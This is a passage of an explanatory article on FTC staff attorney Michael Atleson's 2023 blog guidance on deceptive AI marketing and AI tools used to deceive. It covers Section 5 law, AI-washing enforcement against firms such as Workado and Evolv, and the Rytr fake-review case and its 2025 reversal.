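# Michael Atleson's FTC Guidance on Deceptive AI Claims and Chatbots

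## Who Michael Atleson is and what weight his FTC posts carried

Michael Atleson is an American lawyer who worked on consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2006 to 2025. The FTC enforces competition law and the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Up to five commissioners lead it, and a staff of attorneys, economists and investigators does the daily work. Between February and May 2023, Atleson wrote three posts about artificial intelligence for the agency's Business Blog. He warned companies against exaggerating what their AI products do, selling tools that other people will predictably use to deceive, and using chatbots to steer people into harmful choices. He applied decades-old consumer protection law to products that had been on the market for a few months.

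Atleson worked in general consumer protection before he turned to AI. According to Weingarten (2025), *Longtime FTC attorney leaves agency for DLA Piper*, he began his career in state agencies in Massachusetts and Maine, then joined the FTC's privacy division. He went on to hold several management jobs, including one helping to run the office that educates consumers and businesses for a little over a year. He spent his last six or seven years at the agency in the Division of Advertising Practices, where he specialized in consumer reviews and AI.

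Atleson's AI specialty grew out of a study that Congress directed the FTC to conduct on whether AI could help combat online harms. The harms Congress listed ranged from fraud to terrorism, which is well outside the agency's jurisdiction. Atleson worked for about a year and a half on the resulting 82-page report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, which the FTC released in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time he finished, he told Weingarten, he had "become pretty obsessed with AI." In a 2026 podcast interview, Near Media's *The $300 Billion Review Fraud Problem*, he recalled that many colleagues then saw AI mostly as a privacy matter. He tried to persuade them that it was an advertising matter too.

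He also brought cases and was lead counsel in the one against the security-screening company Evolv. In June 2025 he joined the law firm DLA Piper, where he advises companies on managing AI internally and on the chatbots they offer customers.

### The law that the posts apply

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests, and a practice that meets either test is illegal.

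The commissioners set out the test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has three parts:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. The consumer whose reaction counts is one acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

A shop that sells a "waterproof" watch that stops in the rain has deceived its customers. Atleson gave Weingarten an example to illustrate the third part of the test. If a company uses AI to generate the background of a shoe advertisement, it is unlikely to get into trouble, because few people choose shoes for the background. But the company has a problem if the shoes in the picture aren't the ones on sale. FTC staff judge the net impression of an advertisement, including its images, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead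 anyone. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency is still applying the test, now in a proposed policy statement on AI.

Making a claim without substantiation is a form of deception. When a seller makes a factual claim about a product, buyers reasonably assume that the seller has grounds for it, so a seller without grounds has misled them about having any. The seller must therefore have a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. A company that advertises a mattress as a cure for back pain breaks the law if it has no evidence when the advertisement runs, even if somebody later shows that the mattress works. How much evidence is enough depends on the claim, the harm it would cause if false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. If the advertisement cites a particular kind of proof ("clinical trials show"),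 the seller must have that proof.

A practice can be unfair without a misleading statement. In *The Luring Test*, the third of the 2023 posts, Atleson explained that unfairness requires a substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh. For example, a gym acts unfairly if it keeps charging a member's card after she has properly canceled, because she loses money, she has already done what she could to prevent it, and only the gym gains. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994, so the commissioners cannot loosen it on their own.

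DiResta, Genn and colleagues (2023) reported the FTC's position that Section 5 was "more than sufficient" for regulating AI. Their paper, *2023 Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, summarized a webinar that their law firm, Holland & Knight, held with Atleson in November 2023. The FTC's position concerns which conduct the law covers, not the penalties.

### Why a first offense rarely brings a fine

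Congress gave the FTC a broad ban and a narrow set of punishments. If a company breaks Section 5 and nothing else, the agency can bring an administrative case and order it to stop, or it can ask a federal judge for an injunction. It generally cannot seek a civil penalty, the legal term for a fine of this kind. Congress reserved those penalties mainly for three situations:

- The company has violated an FTC rule, and knew or should have known that the rule prohibited its conduct.
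- The company has violated an FTC order that already binds it.
- The company knew that the commissioners had earlier condemned the same practice in a litigated case against somebody else. The FTC creates this knowledge by mailing companies a "notice of penalty offenses." Settlements don't count as earlier condemnations.

AI is a young field in which companies settle, so excluding settlements leaves few litigated decisions on which to base such a notice.

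Getting money back for customers has also become harder. Section 13(b) of the Act allows the FTC to sue for injunctions, and for decades the agency also used it to recover consumers' losses. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) does not authorize the FTC to recover those losses. The agency can still seek refunds under another section, but that section's slower route requires it to win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Levine (2023), then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, called the loss of this authority a "major blow" in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*.

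So a company that overstates its AI for the first time, when no rule covers the claim, can often expect an order to stop and years of compliance duties. Atleson, who co-led the writing of a rule on fake reviews, told Near Media that this gap was a main reason for the rule. A company that violates it can owe civil penalties for a first violation.

### What force a staff post has

The FTC speaks to businesses through several instruments, and they differ in whom they bind. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

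| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff post | FTC employees | Nobody | None directly; staff may investigate under Section 5 |
| Policy statement | The commissioners, by vote | Nobody outside the agency | None directly; the commissioners may sue under Section 5 |
| Rule | The commissioners, after public comment | Every business within its scope | Civil penalties, even for a first violation |
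| Consent order | The commissioners and one company, by agreement | That company | Civil penalties |
| Court judgment | A judge | The parties; other courts may follow the reasoning | Contempt of court |

The ranking is a little rough. A consent order places tighter duties on the one company that signed it, but a rule may change more behavior because it covers a whole industry. Instruments can also gain authority over time. Fair (2019) notes in an outline of FTC advertising law that a federal appeals court cited the deception statement with approval in 1992, nine years after the commissioners issued it. A staff post cannot gain authority in the same way, because the commissioners do not vote on it and a judge would look to the statute and the precedents.

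Law firms understood this and still told their clients to read the posts. *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI*, published by the law firm Mintz in January 2025, expresses the usual view. It discusses a later piece of FTC staff writing on AI and describes the advice as neither formal guidance nor binding, but as a likely indication of the agency's thinking and enforcement approach. The people who write such posts often work with the people who choose enforcement targets, and Atleson did both jobs.

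His August 2023 post on digital ownership shows how a staff member's post can alert lawyers to an issue the FTC might pursue. Atleson wrote that a company offering a generative AI product "may need to tell customers" whether its training data included copyrighted work. He pointed to older FTC cases about how sellers describe the making of their products, but he cited none that had settled the question for AI. WilmerHale (2023) then told its clients that failing to disclose such material may violate Section 5, rightly keeping Atleson's "may".

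A post might also matter, less directly, once an investigation has begun. DiResta and colleagues reported that the FTC considers what a company knew about its AI system, what it should have known and what it did to reduce the risk when deciding whether to pursue an unfairness case. A company would find it harder to claim it was unaware of a danger that FTC staff had described in public. This affects how staff use their discretion but doesn't make the post a rule.

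### The series and its readers

The three posts belong to a series of six that the FTC called "AI and Your Business."

| Date | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 27, 2023 | Keep your AI claims in check | Exaggerated product claims |
| March 20, 2023 | Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones: AI deception for sale | Tools that others use to deceive |
| May 1, 2023 | The Luring Test: AI and the engineering of consumer trust | Chatbots that steer their users |
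| July 2023 | Watching the detectives | Claims for tools that detect AI-generated content |
| August 2023 | Can't lose what you never had | Digital ownership and creative work |
| June 2024 | Succor borne every minute | Companion, therapy and other humanlike bots |

Atleson wrote all six posts. A speaker's biography, Crummer Graduate School of Business' *Michael Atleson* (2025), credits him with the whole series. Others at the agency had written about AI before him. Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* points out that earlier FTC guidance had concentrated on tools with biased or discriminatory results, and that the February 2023 post added the demand that AI products work as advertised.

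Lawyers were the most attentive readers. Within ten days of the first post, Freshfields' *The FTC Cautions that Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) described it as "more of a warning than guidance." An article on JD Supra, a site that republishes legal commentary, treated three of the 2023 posts as a trilogy, and *Everyone's Talking AI, Including the Federal Trade Commission* (State, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) was a law journal article about that year's guidance. When the FTC sued a business called Automators in August 2023 over earnings claims tied to AI, Mintz (2023) directed clients to Atleson's February post as the way to avoid a similar suit. Inside the agency, Levine cited that post in the notes to his September speech, though even he added the standard disclaimer that his views were not necessarily those of the Commission.

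The posts also reached people who don't read legal alerts, partly because of how Atleson wrote them. He opened one with the film *Ex Machina* and another with a 1970s baseball pitcher who talked to the ball. He told Weingarten that the puns of Lesley Fair, the colleague who ran the blog for years, gave him permission to write that way. Aspen Digital, a program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, named "The Luring Test" to its first Reporting on AI Hall of Fame. The FTC said no other government agency had won. The judges liked the post's grammar as much as its metaphor, because Atleson described companies as designing manipulative tools instead of describing the technology as acting by itself.

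Atleson told Near Media that his FTC posts went "a little bit viral" for government blog posts, but that he had said nothing other people weren't already saying. "It was just that it was coming from a federal agency," he said. That seems to explain the attention the posts received. Many academics and journalists had made similar points about AI hype and chatbot manipulation, but unlike the FTC, they couldn't subpoena companies.

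### The removal of the posts

In March 2025, two months after President Trump made Andrew Ferguson chairman, the FTC removed every Business Blog post from the Biden administration, WIRED reported. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* put the number at more than 300 and found no remaining posts dated between December 21, 2020 and March 7, 2025. All six of Atleson's AI posts are from that period. One FTC insider told WIRED that the agency had used the posts to tell companies what it expected of them on compliance, "in some ways the most important part of enforcement action."

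The objection was partly legal. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* quotes an unnamed FTC source, again via WIRED, who saw "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to preserve their records, and the Open Government Data Act, which governs how they publish data. The concern under the Federal Records Act depends on whether the FTC kept the records after taking the posts off its website, which outsiders couldn't see. The deletions also departed from practice under President Biden, when FTC leaders who disagreed with their predecessors' guidance put warning labels on it and left it online.

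Some of the guidance was back online by late April 2025. Hughes (2025), in *US FTC's guidance reappearing on website, COPPA enforcement emerges as priority*, found eight posts on children's privacy, along with statements on health data breaches, data sharing by cars and the security of financial information, but named no AI posts. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency took down three more AI articles by FTC staff in August and September 2025. When Gizmodo asked why, it received an automatic reply about the government shutdown.

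None of this changed the law, because only Congress can amend or repeal Section 5. A claim about an AI product that was deceptive in February 2025 was still deceptive in April. Companies did lose a readable official account of how staff applied the statute, but not all of it, because New York University's law school had republished "The Luring Test" and "Succor borne every minute" under Atleson's name.

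## Exaggerated claims about what an AI product can do

Atleson's *Keep your AI claims in check* (2023) begins with stories about a creature formed of clay, a puppet that becomes a boy and a computer that takes over a spaceship. He used them to explain why buyers are easy to mislead about artificial intelligence. Generations of fiction about machines that come to life have made people inclined to believe advertisers' claims about it.

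Atleson wrote that the term "artificial intelligence" has many possible definitions, but "one thing is for sure: it's a marketing term." The FTC's lawyers therefore have to work out what a reasonable buyer would take the words to promise and whether the seller can back up that promise, without deciding whether the program is intelligent. Advertisers accused of exaggerating sometimes answer that their words were "puffery", a boast like "the best coffee in town" that no sensible customer takes as fact. Cooley concluded from the post that the FTC would not treat "AI" as puffery. Lawyers now use the term "AI washing" for marketing that overstates what a product's AI does or claims AI that is not there.

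### Four questions for advertisers

Atleson first asked advertisers whether they were exaggerating what their product could do. As an example of something no existing technology can do, he gave making trustworthy predictions of human behavior in general. He added that a performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support, or if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions. Suppose a transcription program makes few errors with one speaker in a quiet room. An advertisement that gives only that error rate would mislead the manager of a noisy call center, and could break the law, unless the seller clearly discloses the limit.

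He then asked whether the seller was promising that an AI product beats one without AI, perhaps to justify a higher price or influence decisions about staff. Such a comparison needs its own evidence. If a résumé screener picks good employees 80 percent of the time, the seller can't know whether it outperforms human recruiters without measuring how often they do the same. Atleson acknowledged that such proof may be impossible to get, and wrote that sellers in that position shouldn't make the claim. Weak evidence for comparisons remains common. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that the National Advertising Division, an industry self-regulatory body, keeps finding claims of higher productivity based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

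The third question, about risk, goes beyond advertising. Atleson told companies to learn the reasonably foreseeable risks of an AI product before putting it on the market. He said a company can't avoid responsibility just by blaming the outside developer who built the technology, or by calling it a "black box" that the company didn't understand or know how to test.

Both excuses fail under the ordinary law of deception. The seller makes the claim to the customer, so the seller needs a reasonable basis for it. A developer's test results may provide that basis if they cover the advertised use, but the developer's reputation is not enough. Debevoise's *Risks of Overselling Your AI* (2023) warned companies not to repeat a vendor's claims without checking them. A company can measure a black-box system's error rate by testing it on examples with known answers. If the company has no way to test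 the product, it has no basis for saying how well the product works.

Foreseeable risk also matters for unfairness. The FTC's *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025), a staff post to which Atleson contributed, describes the agency's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system falsely tagged shoppers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color, and that the company had taken no reasonable steps to test its accuracy before using it. Rite Aid also had no procedure for tracking false matches afterward. The shoppers hadn't bought anything because of a claim about AI, and they could hardly avoid a system they hadn't chosen. Atleson's wording is a little broader than the statute, because Section 5 contains no separate duty to study risks. A company that doesn't study the risks breaks the law only if its conduct is also deceptive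 or unfair, though failing to study them makes both more likely.

Atleson's last question was whether the product uses AI at all. He warned that FTC technologists can "look under the hood" during an investigation, and that using an AI tool to develop a product doesn't put AI in the product. Falsely labeling a product as AI-powered is deceptive if the AI matters to buyers. Borderline products are harder to judge because "AI" has no agreed definition. Cooley found it challenging to say what evidence would satisfy the FTC, and Debevoise suggested that companies write their own definition and use it consistently.

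### Operation AI Comply, DoNotPay and Evolv

In September 2024, the FTC announced five actions under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers of online business opportunities who promised income with the help of AI. The fourth was against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. The fifth, against DoNotPay, concerned how well its product worked.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an "AI Lawyer" that it called "the world's first robot lawyer," according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. Under the settlement, which the commissioners approved 5-0, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional.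 The slogan compared the chatbot with human lawyers, and DoNotPay had no evidence for that comparison, so the FTC didn't need to show that any particular document the chatbot wrote was bad.

The FTC's case against Evolv followed in November 2024, outside the sweep, with Atleson as lead counsel, according to Weingarten. Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that screen people for weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. It claimed that the scanners detected weapons, ignored harmless belongings, and outperformed ordinary metal detectors. The FTC alleged that they had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing, and had set off alarms over harmless items that students carry. Evolv paid no money but agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. This vote was also 5-0.

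Evolv promised schools a scanner that would catch weapons without causing false alarms, and the claim was attractive because it offered both. Making a scanner more sensitive helps it catch more weapons but also causes more false alarms, so Evolv needed evidence that its scanner could do both at the same sensitivity setting.

### Workado's 98 percent

The case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, shows how a real test result can become a deceptive claim. For $49 a month, Workado sold unlimited use of a tool that highlighted sentences that seemed machine-written. It advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, at times 98.3 percent, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Atleson had written about exaggerated claims for such detectors in his July 2023 post, "Watching the detectives." Workado kept advertising its figure until June 2024.

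According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company's tool used a model that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis and posted online for anyone to use. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published how well it did on several kinds of text. Workado took its 98.3 percent figure from the results for academic writing and advertised it to marketers. It ran no tests of its own on marketing copy or on text from the other chatbots it named.

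The students' other results were much worse. On a mix of human and AI writing that was not academic, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent. It recognized only 53.2 percent of the non-academic texts written by AI. Accuracy is the share of all documents, human and AI, that the tool sorts correctly, while the 53.2 percent covers only AI-written ones. The FTC blurred this difference in its press release by giving 53 percent as the accuracy on general-purpose content. The figures for 100 marketing documents are as follows, assuming that the advertised rate applies equally to human and AI writing.

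| 100 documents | At the advertised 98.3 percent | On the figures the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| All written by AI | 98 caught, 2 missed | 53 caught, 47 missed |
| A mix of human and AI writing | 98 sorted correctly, 2 incorrectly | At best 74 or 75 sorted correctly, 25 or 26 incorrectly |

Neither figure measures how often the tool mislabels human writing as AI, but this can be estimated roughly. If both figures came from one test with 50 AI documents and 50 human ones, the tool would have caught about 27 of the AI documents and would have needed to identify about 48 of the human ones correctly to reach 74.5 percent overall. On that assumption, most of its errors would be AI texts it missed. The FTC's remark that the tool did "no better than a coin toss" is therefore fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected, but too harsh as a description of the tool's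 overall accuracy.

In the complaint's single count, the FTC alleges that the 98 percent claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when Workado made it. The FTC need only show a lack of substantiation, which is easier because Workado had no evidence that the figure held for marketing copy when it ran the advertisements.

The commissioners accepted the settlement 3-0 in April 2025 and made it final in August, also by a 3-0 vote, the FTC announced. Workado paid no money. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out its duties, most of which last 20 years:

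- It may claim that a detector works only if the claim is not misleading and competent, reliable evidence supports it.
- It must keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim.
- It must email eligible customers about the settlement.
- It must report on its compliance after one year and for three years after that.

Each future violation could cost up to $53,088. The privacy group EPIC (2025) cited Atleson's February 2023 post as one of the warnings available to Workado. It asked the FTC to require independent testing of the detector before any new claim, because ordinary buyers can't check an algorithm themselves. It also wanted the FTC to call the conduct unfair as well as deceptive, arguing that customers pay for a service that can't perform as promised and can't avoid a defect that the seller conceals. The FTC kept to the one count on the accuracy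 claim and didn't require independent testing.

### AI-washing cases since January 2025

Workado was one of several AI-washing cases that the FTC pursued after the change of administration. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to review its investigations and past orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) found that the FTC had "largely ceased" enforcement over the capabilities of AI products. But Atleson told Near Media in mid-2026 that the agency was still bringing AI-washing cases, "including this year."

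The two accounts are compatible because Skadden was using "capabilities" narrowly, to mean cases like Rytr, where the FTC objects to what a tool enables its users to do. Skadden expected cases over false statements about capabilities to continue, and it gave recent examples. The web-accessibility company accessiBe had settled for $1 million over claims that its AI could make websites meet accessibility guidelines. Click Profit and its co-defendants had judgments of more than $20 million against them for deceptive practices, including falsely claiming to use advanced AI.

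FTC cases from 2026 support Atleson's warning. In January, the agency resolved its February 2025 lawsuit against Growth Cave, which told customers that its AI software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that customers had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages to prospective buyers. The proposed orders would bar the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to raise revenue or efficiency. DLA Piper, Atleson's current firm, interprets this as covering both false claims that a product uses AI and exaggerated claims about its results.

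In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI over claims about replacing human employees and about agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision. DLA Piper (2025) took the suit as a sign that the FTC didn't see the White House plan as a barrier to enforcement. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) adds that the company had allegedly promised buyers substantial earnings. The FTC voted 2-0 to settle the following March. It obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the defendants couldn't pay. They owed $50,000 and accepted a ban on selling business opportunities.

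In May, the FTC brought a new case against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. They had sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from people's smart devices and target those people with local ads. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The companies had also claimed that people opted in to the listening when they accepted the terms required to install an app. The FTC said that accepting those terms was not consent, and that the service itself would have violated Section 5 if it had worked. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, for refunds to Cox's customers. The commissioners accepted the settlements 2-0 and made them final by the same vote in August, PPC Land reported.

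DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts Cox as the thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024, whereas Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. Fleischaker may be including cases in which AI played a smaller part. Even DLA Piper's lower count shows that enforcement continued.

DLA Piper also found that seven of the last eight cases involved marketing to other businesses. Many of those buyers were small firms or people hoping to start one, who are not much better able than a household to test a vendor's software. Fleischaker notes that the same standards apply when the buyer is a sophisticated company.

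The official reasons for these cases have changed more than the cases have. In Senate testimony in April 2026, Chairman Ferguson presented the cases as a way to help the AI market grow by acting against companies that undermine innovation through deception. The argument is sound, though limited, because honest sellers of good detectors lose customers to sellers who lie about bad ones. It also gives an administration that favors AI a reason to keep enforcing the law that Atleson described in 2023.

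### How better AI affects the test

Atleson's remark about predicting human behavior described the technology of February 2023 and wasn't a legal standard. A company with good evidence could make a claim today that nobody could have supported then. For example, a seller of legal software could give the same problems to its chatbot and to a group of lawyers, and have experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the chatbot did as well as the lawyers, the seller could say so for the kinds of problems it had tested. The result wouldn't justify DoNotPay's old advertisements, because a company must have evidence for its claims when it makes them.

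Evidence can also go out of date. A detector that recognizes the output of one generation of chatbots may fail on the next, and the seller's old test won't show this. The Workado order therefore requires the company to have sufficiently timely evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it. The order leaves how recent the evidence must be to the standards of the field and doesn't require Workado to improve its product, so CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* goes too far when it says the company must repeat the tests and update the software for every public claim. But if Workado wants to advertise that its detector catches text from a new chatbot, a test on ChatGPT's research abstracts from 2023 won't be enough.

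## Tools that other people can use to deceive

The FTC's *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*, dated March 20, 2023, covers AI products that help people deceive others. Atleson wrote it three weeks after his post on exaggerated claims. It distinguishes the "fake AI problem," in which a seller uses the term "AI" to mislead buyers about a product, from the "AI fake problem," in which somebody uses a real AI product to create or spread a deception. Atleson considered AI fakes the deeper threat. He wrote that fraudsters could use chatbots to write phishing emails, fake reviews and malware, and cloned voices for extortion and impostor scams.

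AI fakes do harm because the product works well, unlike fake AI, which does harm because the product works worse than advertised. Better models therefore make fraud with AI fakes easier, though they also make it easier to advertise AI products honestly.

Atleson's central claim was that Section 5 can apply to a company that makes, sells or uses a tool "effectively designed to deceive – even if that's not its intended or sole purpose." On that reading, a seller can't defend itself just by showing that it meant no harm or that the tool also has an honest use. The statute doesn't contain the phrase, and FTC commissioners later disagreed about how far the older cases support it.

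### Safeguards before release

Atleson wanted companies to consider the reasonably foreseeable ways people could misuse a product, starting at the design stage, and to decide whether the risk was too high to sell it. He borrowed the point from *Jurassic Park*, in which a mathematician scolds executives for being too preoccupied with whether they could build something to think about whether they should.

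A company that goes ahead should take all reasonable precautions before release. Atleson thought that warning customers against misuse would hardly deter criminals, and he asked for durable, built-in features that third parties couldn't remove. For example, if an app copies a person's voice from a short recording, forbidding fraud in its terms of service won't stop a fraudster. Requiring the speaker to read a random sentence aloud first would make it harder to clone a stranger's voice from an old video. This advice is hardest to follow for companies that publish their models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards.

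Atleson also warned against relying on detection after a tool is released. Researchers who build detectors are in an arms race with the companies that build generators, and by the time somebody spots a fake, the fraudster has often moved on. AI-written text was especially hard to recognize, even with a detector such as Workado's. In any case, he wrote, consumers shouldn't have to work out whether somebody is using AI to scam them.

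Atleson's warning to advertisers relied on existing legal theory. An advertiser that misleads its audience with a celebrity deepfake deceives people directly, and the FTC had already brought cases over fake dating profiles and phony followers.

Some lawyers presented the advice about safeguards as a duty. *FTC Cautions Against Use of AI Designed to Deceive*, a summary for advertisers in Advertising Law Updates, states that deterrence measures "are necessary", whereas Atleson had written that they "should be" durable and built in. Section 5 imposes no separate duty to include safeguards, just as it imposes none to study risks. The FTC would have to show that selling the tool without safeguards was unfair, or that the seller had supplied the means for someone else to deceive.

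### Means and instrumentalities

In an ordinary deception case, a seller misleads its own customer. When a supplier provides a tool that someone else uses to deceive, the supplier may never have any contact with the consumer who loses money. Under the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, the supplier can still violate Section 5 by giving the user the means to deceive.

The doctrine goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). Winsted sold clothing with labels that falsely described it as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the truth. The Supreme Court held Winsted responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

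In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a 2025 decision about the writing tool Rytr, the commissioners recognized at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material. The promoter of a pyramid scheme, for example, gives recruits false claims that they repeat to others.
- The supplier provides a product that is inherently deceptive. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the original Rytr case as a commissioner, included products with no use except breaking the law. His examples were mislabeled art and the punch boards that shops used to run illegal lotteries.
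- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company that used it to pass off other clocks as Waltham's. The clockmaker knew and did nothing, so the court held it liable.

The FTC can more easily hold the supplier of a single-purpose tool liable because the product itself is evidence of how it will be used. The maker of a punch board doesn't need to know which shop will run the lottery, since a shop can hardly use the board for anything else. Buying a general-purpose tool doesn't show that a customer intends to deceive anyone, so the FTC has to show what the supplier knew, or should have known, about how customers were using it.

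Atleson's post goes further than these cases. He asked companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Any maker of word processors can foresee that somebody will write a fraudulent letter, even with no reason to suspect a particular customer.

The doctrine is also less consistent than the list suggests. In a dissent published with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Ferguson wrote that it "becomes less coherent the closer one looks." The FTC has described it as direct liability for the supplier's own violation, but courts have described the makers of punch boards as aiding and abetting their customers. This gives suppliers two arguments, both of which Rytr's defenders made. If the liability is direct, a supplier can argue that it never made a false statement, and if it is a kind of aiding and abetting, that it didn't know what the customer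 was doing.

### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases" for texts such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one of them was "Testimonial & Review." According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language and a tone, typed a few words, and received up to three reviews to copy. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo," the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

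Rytr charged $29 a month for unlimited text. According to its own records, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of almost one a minute. Another generated more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services.

The FTC alleged in two counts that Rytr had provided the means to deceive, and that offering the tool was unfair because it had little or no legitimate use and would probably fill the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the commissioners accepted the consent order 3-2 in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply. The order, made final on December 16, barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to or advertised for generating reviews.

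Ferguson and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented. Both stressed that the FTC hadn't identified any published review written with Rytr, let alone a false one that misled a shopper.

Holyoak concentrated on unfairness. She argued that the FTC had assumed users posted the drafts unchanged, but a user can correct a draft, and even a wrong one can jog the memory. A dog owner who reads that a shampoo reduces shedding might recall that her own dog has been shedding more, and write that instead. Holyoak also asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected people to post them without reviewing them. She thought the ban was too broad even if Rytr had broken the law, and she objected to using a settlement to advance a theory that a court would probably reject.

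Ferguson argued against the deception count. Because the tool had both lawful and unlawful uses, he said, the FTC had to show that Rytr knew it was taking part in somebody else's deception. Otherwise, the makers of pencils, smartphones and word processors would also be liable. He drew on copyright law, where the Supreme Court had allowed the sale of Betamax video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, even though people could make illegal copies with them. The Court later treated the file-sharing company Grokster differently because it had distributed its software intending to promote infringement. Ferguson also thought the case was a premature move into AI regulation and could chill innovation and free speech. But he conceded that he might have supported it if the tool had no legitimate use.

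The comparison with pencils is flawed because Rytr's tool itself invented the details that could mislead a shopper, such as a shinier coat. Holyoak replied that users decide whether to revise or post a draft, so they are responsible for any misrepresentation. That is a reasonable answer for someone who checks the draft, but a weak one for the subscriber who was generating a review nearly every minute.

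In December, the FTC (2024) wrote to its critics, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade groups, that the case was "narrowly focused on the facts". It hadn't concluded that every company offering to generate reviews was breaking the law. It pointed again to the volume of reviews and how little input they needed, but it didn't answer the objection that it had found no published review.

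The volume is good evidence that the heaviest users were generating fake reviews, since no honest customer could review 83,000 moving jobs. It is weaker evidence about the tool as a whole, because the FTC didn't say how many people had used it for one or two reviews. The biggest gap is that the FTC never alleged that Rytr had noticed these numbers, which came from the company's own records, or had reason to know that subscribers were posting fakes. A case about the heaviest users, with evidence that Rytr had seen what they were doing, would have been much closer to *Waltham Watch*.

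The FTC could also have chosen a narrower remedy. Three consumer groups asked it to add a requirement to the ban that Rytr restrict output when a user's prompts were clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk, but the FTC declined. As a replacement for the ban, this limit would have been the kind of built-in safeguard Atleson recommended, and honest customers could still have used Rytr for first drafts.

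### The reversal after the AI Action Plan

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for a review of FTC orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson, by then chairman, and Commissioner Mark Meador voted 2-0 to set aside the Rytr order, with the company's consent. The order was supposed to last 20 years and had been in effect for a year and six days. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identifies this as the FTC's first action under that part of the plan. Skadden found that the agency had apparently reopened and set aside a final order on its own initiative only one or two other times in two decades.

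The commissioners followed the two dissents. They wrote that Rytr had created no deceptive marketing material, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use. In their view, the unfairness count failed because the agency had shown no likely injury and had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. They also wrote, incorrectly, that the 2024 complaint described honest uses, such as producing an editable first draft. The paragraph they cited covers only how quickly the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews.

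The commissioners' reasoning depended less on innovation than the FTC's press release suggests. They argued that an order not based on a violation protects nobody, so any burden it puts on AI is undue. They named no product that Rytr or another company had held back because of the order. Their decision therefore gives little indication of how they would treat a legally sound order that also slowed a company down. It also leaves the doctrine of means and instrumentalities in place, including liability for a supplier that has reason to know what its customers are doing.

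### Atleson on Rytr and image generators

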